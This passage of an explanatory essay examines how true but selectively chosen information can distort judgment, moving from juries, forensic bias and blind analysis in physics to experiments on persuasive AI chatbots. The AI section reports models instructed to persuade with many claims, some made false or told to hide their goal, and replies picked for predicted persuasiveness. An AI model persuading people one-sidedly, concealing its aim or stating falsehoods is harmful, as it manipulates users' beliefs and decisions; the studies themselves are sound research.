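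If jurors hear something they shouldn't, the closest substitute for blinding is to declare a mistrial and retry the case before a new jury. The new jury can still hear all the admissible evidence, though witnesses may remember less the second time. Retrials are expensive, and Sandberg and colleagues report that courts are very reluctant to order them.

### Fingerprints and the facts around them

Forensic examiners also learn things that should not affect their conclusions. A fingerprint examiner compares the ridges in a print from a crime scene with those in a suspect's print, and a confession does not change the ridges. Yet *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified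 alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) reports another experiment, in which examiners often abandoned an earlier match after hearing that it was a mistake. It also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines.

The researchers in these two fingerprint experiments made up the stories. The results show that examiners use what they are told about a case, but not that true stories make them less accurate, because a false story can only mislead. The psychologist Itiel Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian used a real case instead. Analysts' opinions of the same DNA mixture depended on whether they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain.

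According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023), some forensic scientists argue that context makes their conclusions more accurate. This can be true of an individual examiner, since most people who confess are guilty and an examiner who leans toward a match after a confession will often be right. But the court wants to know what the fingerprint adds to the confession, and it can no longer tell if the confession influenced the examiner. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (2023) makes the general point that context can compromise the independence of separate pieces of evidence.

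Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 10 before the jury hears any evidence. If guilty suspects are ten times as likely to confess as innocent ones, a confession brings the odds to even. A fingerprint from the scene is too smudged to show anything, but the examiner knows about the confession and reports a match because of it. If jurors treat a match as 100 times as likely when the suspect is guilty, they will put the odds at 100 to 1. They will be 99 percent sure when they should be 50 percent sure, because they have counted the confession twice. It was true that the suspect confessed, and the error came from telling the examiner as well as the jury.

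Some true facts do not help a forensic examiner and can bias the comparison. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* gives the example of an examiner who sees photographs of mutilated murder victims and unconsciously accepts a weaker resemblance between prints as a match. The photographs may be accurate, but they are not evidence of whose print it is. The paper describes a model by Bill Thompson in which lowering the standard of proof in this way can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

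### Controlling the order of information

Some crime laboratories now withhold information that examiners don't need for their task. Someone else has to decide what to withhold, and may remove a detail that would have helped. Examiners also need some information that might bias them, such as the suspect's print in a fingerprint comparison.

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the fingerprint from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. Otherwise, they may notice a feature in the suspect's clear print and then think they can see it in the smudged one. The FBI moved toward this order partly because it had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. An official investigation found that this kind of circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

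*Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) describes an expanded version that applies to other kinds of expert. It orders information so that experts see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant first. A forensic pathologist would examine the body before learning anything else about the death, and a handwriting expert would study the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

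This order loses no relevant information, because the examiner eventually receives all of it. If the examiner writes down an opinion at each stage, they have an earlier judgment to go back to, which Fischhoff's students lacked, and anyone can see what changed their mind. The procedure takes longer, and it can still lose something in practice, because a faint feature that an examiner notices only after seeing the suspect's print may be real. A laboratory that forbids revisions will miss such features, but allowing revisions lets some of the bias back in.

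### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists sometimes hide their own results from themselves. Analyzing an experiment involves many decisions, such as which readings to discard as noise and how to correct for a detector's faults. An analyst who knows what theory predicts may keep looking for errors while the answer seems wrong and stop once it seems right. Even if each correction is sound, the final answer will tend to drift toward the expected one.

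In a blind analysis, physicists make these decisions before they see the answer. One method is to add a secret number to the measurement. If the true value is 10.0 and the secret number is 3.7, the analysts see 13.7. They can still check whether data from different months agree, because every figure is off by the same amount, but they can't tell whether the result matches the theory. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, used a blind analysis to measure the magnetism of a particle called the muon. Two people outside the team set one of its clocks to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret until the analysis was finished.

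Adding a secret number to a result loses no information, because the analysts subtract it later. Until then, they can't tell whether their answer is far from the expected one, which is often a sign that someone has made a mistake. If they discover a mistake only after learning the secret number, they must either publish a result they know is wrong or correct it while knowing which answer they hoped for.

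Physicists searching for a new particle may instead hide the part of the data where it would appear until they have decided how to count events there. This can do more harm, because they may not notice a fault that affects only the hidden data until they have seen that data and can no longer correct the fault blindly.

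## Experiments with AI systems that supply the facts

A judge can keep evidence from a jury, and a colleague can keep a confession from a fingerprint examiner, but someone talking to an AI chatbot usually has nobody to screen the information. The chatbot can also send several hundred words of facts in a second. It therefore has some of the advantages that the earlier models gave to a more capable sender, because it can choose which facts are available, predict how the receiver will respond, and set the volume and order of the facts. Researchers have now tested such systems on tens of thousands of people, mostly by measuring how much a conversation changes their minds.

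### Counting claims in 91,000 conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged messages with a language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, and rated the statements again. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade participants of a particular position. They measured persuasion by comparing these participants' later ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The experiments used 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

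The researchers also gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. Some had the model tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen to the participant's views before arguing. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a model that was free to choose its own methods.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in the models' messages. It found 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim. Two professional fact-checkers did the same work on 198 messages, and their results correlated closely with GPT-4o's (0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy).

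Instructions that raised the number of checkable claims in a conversation also tended to raise persuasion. The average correlation was 0.76, but this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

Both figures compare sets of instructions, not individual participants. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the pattern can't arise from persuadable people prompting the models to make more claims. But an instruction to use evidence may also change a message's tone and structure, so the slope may not be the effect of adding one fact to an otherwise identical conversation.

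In the most persuasive conversations, the models made 22.1 claims on average and moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points across all conversations. At a slope of 0.30 points per claim, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

The checking model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate overall, but only about 70 percent in the most persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether the false claims made the conversations more persuasive. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, so a sender who used only true ones might lose little influence,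 although the researchers did not test a model restricted to true claims.

### Slowing the AI down

If an AI's advantage comes from volume, reducing the volume should remove it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by comparing newer models with human persuaders on ten UK policy issues. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who were paid to research the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

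The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, and 43 of them came back for training. They practiced against the AI, saw how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. In the same round, the researchers tested an AI whose messages were about as long as the debaters' and arrived about as slowly.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
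|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after training | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |

(The debaters' claim counts follow from the reported gain of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, after training.)

The slowed AI did no better than the trained debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. The researchers changed the length and the delay together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of less text from the effect of more time to think about it.

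Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. Counting only the accurate claims reduced this to 75 percent, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that claims persuade whether or not they are true. Some of the drop could reflect errors in the accuracy ratings. But participants also seemed unable to spot falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

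The table also suggests that claim density is only part of the explanation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the trained debaters but was no more persuasive, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen their facts more carefully or responded better to what the other person had written.

Most of the influence had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

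### How a pile of true claims could mislead

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters most to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is.

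A sensible listener could respond in either of the first two ways. The third is a mistake if the sender has picked only the claims that favor one side, as the horse race illustrates. Suppose horse A has had 100 training runs. If it is fit, 60 of them were fast, and if it is unfit, 40 were. It is equally likely to be fit or unfit, and it will win only if it is fit. A bet again wins $1 or loses $2, so the listener should back the horse only if its chance of winning is above two in three.

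A stable hand who wants the listener to bet describes twelve fast runs, all truthfully. He could have done this whether or not the horse was fit, so a listener who knows that he mentions only fast runs stays at 50 percent and does not bet. A listener who treats the runs as a random sample multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, after each one:

| Fast runs described | Chance of winning, if the listener takes them as a random sample |
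|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 12 | 99% |

Two true remarks are enough to make this listener bet, at an expected loss of 50 cents. The other ten don't change the decision but make the listener much surer of it, and someone who is 99 percent sure will probably be harder to talk out of the bet or will bet more.

The careful listener in this example knows how the stable hand chooses his remarks, but participants in the persuasion experiments generally did not know that the researchers had assigned the AI a side. If they took its facts as a fair sample of the evidence, they would have changed their views too much even if every fact was true. Telling them about the assignment should therefore reduce the shift.

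### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of notice with a fuller one. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label marking the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuading with facts, and the order to hide its goal.

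The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the label alone, which is practically the same. The shift was 6.3 points with the instructions on display, so these participants removed about half of the influence.

The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In every group, 98 or 99 percent correctly said afterward that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The fuller notice told people which way the chatbot would push them, which a person must know to correct a judgment. People also saw it before the conversation, whereas jurors are told to disregard evidence only after they have taken it in. Participants who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder toward the chatbot. They still wrote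 slightly more messages after the two required exchanges than people who had seen no notice.

The notice did not tell people how far to correct, and the experiment did not measure how far they should have moved. If the chatbot's facts were worthless, the right shift was zero, and even the warned group, at 6.3 points, moved too far. If the facts were sound and fairly chosen, the unwarned group's shift of 12.6 points might have been about right, in which case the warning made people's opinions worse. The warned group's average is closer to the right shift only if the right shift is below about 9.5 points, halfway between the two groups. The experiment also doesn't show whether people discounted the false claims more than the true ones or trusted everything from the chatbot less.

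Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and they note that the effect of the notice could weaken as people get used to it. It is also unclear which part of the notice worked. Learning that someone had ordered the chatbot to hide its purpose might make people suspicious even if they didn't consider which facts it had left out.

### Answers that appear unasked

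In these conversations, people at least expected to discuss the topic. Search engines and writing assistants now often show an AI's answer before anyone asks for one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people can disregard such answers. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the color of an animated turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

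In the first experiment, participants who could not consult the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6 percent. Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. In one of these experiments, participants had to request the advice, and in the next it appeared automatically. The table shows the results when money was at stake. The last column gives average earnings, estimated from the other figures.

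| Condition | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Earnings over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (first experiment) | 41% | 27% | 32% | −3 cents |
| AI advice on request | 8% | 16% | 76% | −36 cents |
| No AI (second experiment) | 39% | 27% | 34% | −4 cents |
| AI advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 79% | −39 cents |

People who saw the advice automatically could have ignored it, and would have been about 35 cents better off on average if they had. Having to ask for it made little difference, because people with money at stake still requested it for 4.5 of the six questions. The advice also made people more confident. In an earlier experiment without money at stake, participants who could consult the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those who could not.

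Money helped somewhat. When the advice appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, people declined only 1 percent of the questions and answered 7 percent correctly. With money at stake, they declined 7 percent and answered 14 percent correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the AI affects people's willingness to use their own judgment more than their ability to use it. The large gap that remained could still reflect both, since the stakes were only a few cents.

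The advice was false, so these losses are not examples of harm from true information. Participants also had no particular reason to think it was wrong, so they misjudged the source rather than failing to ignore a fact they knew to be useless. The experiments do show that people seldom ignore an answer already in front of them, even when they are free to and would earn more by doing so.

### Learning which adviser to discount

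A person could avoid such losses by discounting an AI with a bad record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to do so. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each discussion, the student learned the correct answer. In the fifth discussion, the chatbot always argued against the student's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

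| Chatbot's record in the first four discussions | Students it persuaded in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students adjusted to the chatbot's record, but not enough. On a question with two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the student can pick the other answer. Yet after four wrong arguments in a row, most students still accepted the fifth. The researchers had chosen a question the students were unsure about, and estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

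On this last question, the chatbot persuaded 76 percent of students when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong, a gap that chance could explain. Students were 51 percent accurate before the discussion and 47 percent accurate afterward.

Without feedback, students did not adjust to the chatbot's record. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who learned the correct answers followed a consistently helpful AI 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. People who received no feedback followed the helpful AI 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. Feedback had also helped the students tested by Loewenstein and colleagues choose whose guesses to rely on.

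Students in the first experiment also could not tell why a chatbot was unreliable. Those with the unhelpful one thought it almost equally likely that it was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters because an ignorant adviser makes random errors, while one with an aim picks the facts that serve that aim. A listener therefore needs to discount even the accurate claims of an adviser with an aim.

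Source-based rules such as blocking a sender depend on someone knowing the sender's record. People can learn a weather forecaster's record because the outcome is clear the next day, but on many political and personal questions nobody ever supplies the correct answer.

### When the facts improve beliefs

People can also be worse off if they discount an AI's facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to an AI that answered those reasons with evidence. In the first of two experiments, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

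Other groups in this experiment had the same conversation with one feature changed. When the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. The AI still told people the theory was false, but it used stories and emotional appeals instead of facts. Removing the facts removed about two-thirds of the effect. No other change detectably reduced the effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more.

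Some conspiracies are real, but evidence clearly contradicts many popular conspiracy theories, so most of these participants probably ended up with more accurate beliefs. The second experiment compared the AI's counterarguments with a conversation on an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Confidence fell by 14.6 points after the counterarguments and by 1.4 points after the unrelated conversation.

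One variation in the first experiment tests whether persuasion depends on claim density. When the researchers asked the AI to be brief, it used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Based on the slope of 0.30 points per claim in the political experiments, this should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. But the effect was an estimated 2.7 points larger, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The two studies counted claims differently and measured different beliefs, so the slope may not apply here. Costello and colleagues suggest that having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it.

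Another group learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their confidence fell by 9.1 points, almost as much as with no warning. The researchers estimated a probability of 97 percent or higher that the warning left at least half of the effect intact. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, by contrast, halved their chatbot's effect.

Only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warning revealed an order to conceal the goal. The results may also differ because of the kind of fact involved. Someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave may learn that a rod along its top edge held it out. This removes the reason for doubt, regardless of who points it out or why. Listeners usually have to weigh facts in favor of a government policy against others that the speaker may have left out, so it makes more sense to discount those facts when the speaker is biased.

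### Which of the sender's advantages mattered

The experiments provide the most evidence about volume. On political issues, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and restricting an AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over trained debaters. The experiments provide less evidence about order, since none of them varied it. Being able to respond to the listener helped. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same AI. But in the conspiracy study, one message that answered a person's stated reasons retained an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect.

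Hackenburg and colleagues tested prediction in two ways in the 2025 experiments. In one, the AI received information about the participant, such as their starting opinion, their reasons for it, and in some versions age, education and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. In the other, they trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

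Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points for the models with publicly available code that the researchers had trained themselves, and about 0.6 points for commercial ones. In the first group, the selected replies contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, these would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the predictions seem to have picked out something besides the number of claims.

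These gains are small, but the researchers were predicting what persuades people, whereas the bookmaker described earlier predicted which remark a particular listener would misuse. None of the experiments gave an AI a record of a person's past mistakes and a reason to exploit them. The results on personalization are therefore weak evidence about a sender that has talked to the same person every day for a year.

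The researchers also varied whether an AI used facts, but not which true facts it left out. The AI selected evidence for its assigned position, and the studies report no comparison with a chatbot that gave both sides. These results therefore cannot show how much of the shift came from learning relevant facts and how much from seeing only the favorable ones.

### Persuasion and harm

A change of opinion does not show that a person was made worse off. The conspiracy believers very probably benefited, and most political issues have no agreed answer against which to judge whether people's views became more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study came closer to measuring a real decision by asking participants how much of a £1 bonus they would give to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI about the concrete results of donations gave 21 pence more than a control group, while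 those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The AI's messages cost people money, but donors who have learned what a donation achieves may be glad they gave.

The participants had also agreed to take part, and researchers paid them. In the 2025 experiments, people had to complete only two exchanges but completed seven on average, which may reflect the kind of person who joins online studies. Outside a study, someone who does not want to hear from a campaign's chatbot can close the window. Participants in these experiments could hardly refuse to listen, which is Neth's remedy, so the effects could look larger than they would be elsewhere. But people use chatbots repeatedly, and none of these experiments followed anyone through months of regular conversations.

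None of these experiments asked people to set aside a fact they knew to be true, so they do not test free disposal directly. A direct test could use Jones and colleagues' questions, which have known answers. One group would answer without talking to the AI. A second would first talk to an AI that used only true claims, all chosen to favor one answer. A third would have the same conversation, learn how the AI had chosen its claims, and then try to answer as if the conversation had never happened.

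Paying everyone for accuracy would give them a reason to do well. If the second group did worse than the first on average, the true claims did harm. If the third group also did worse than the first, people could not undo that harm even when they knew its source. The researchers could then repeat the test with three claims and with thirty to see whether true claims are harder to ignore when there are more of them.
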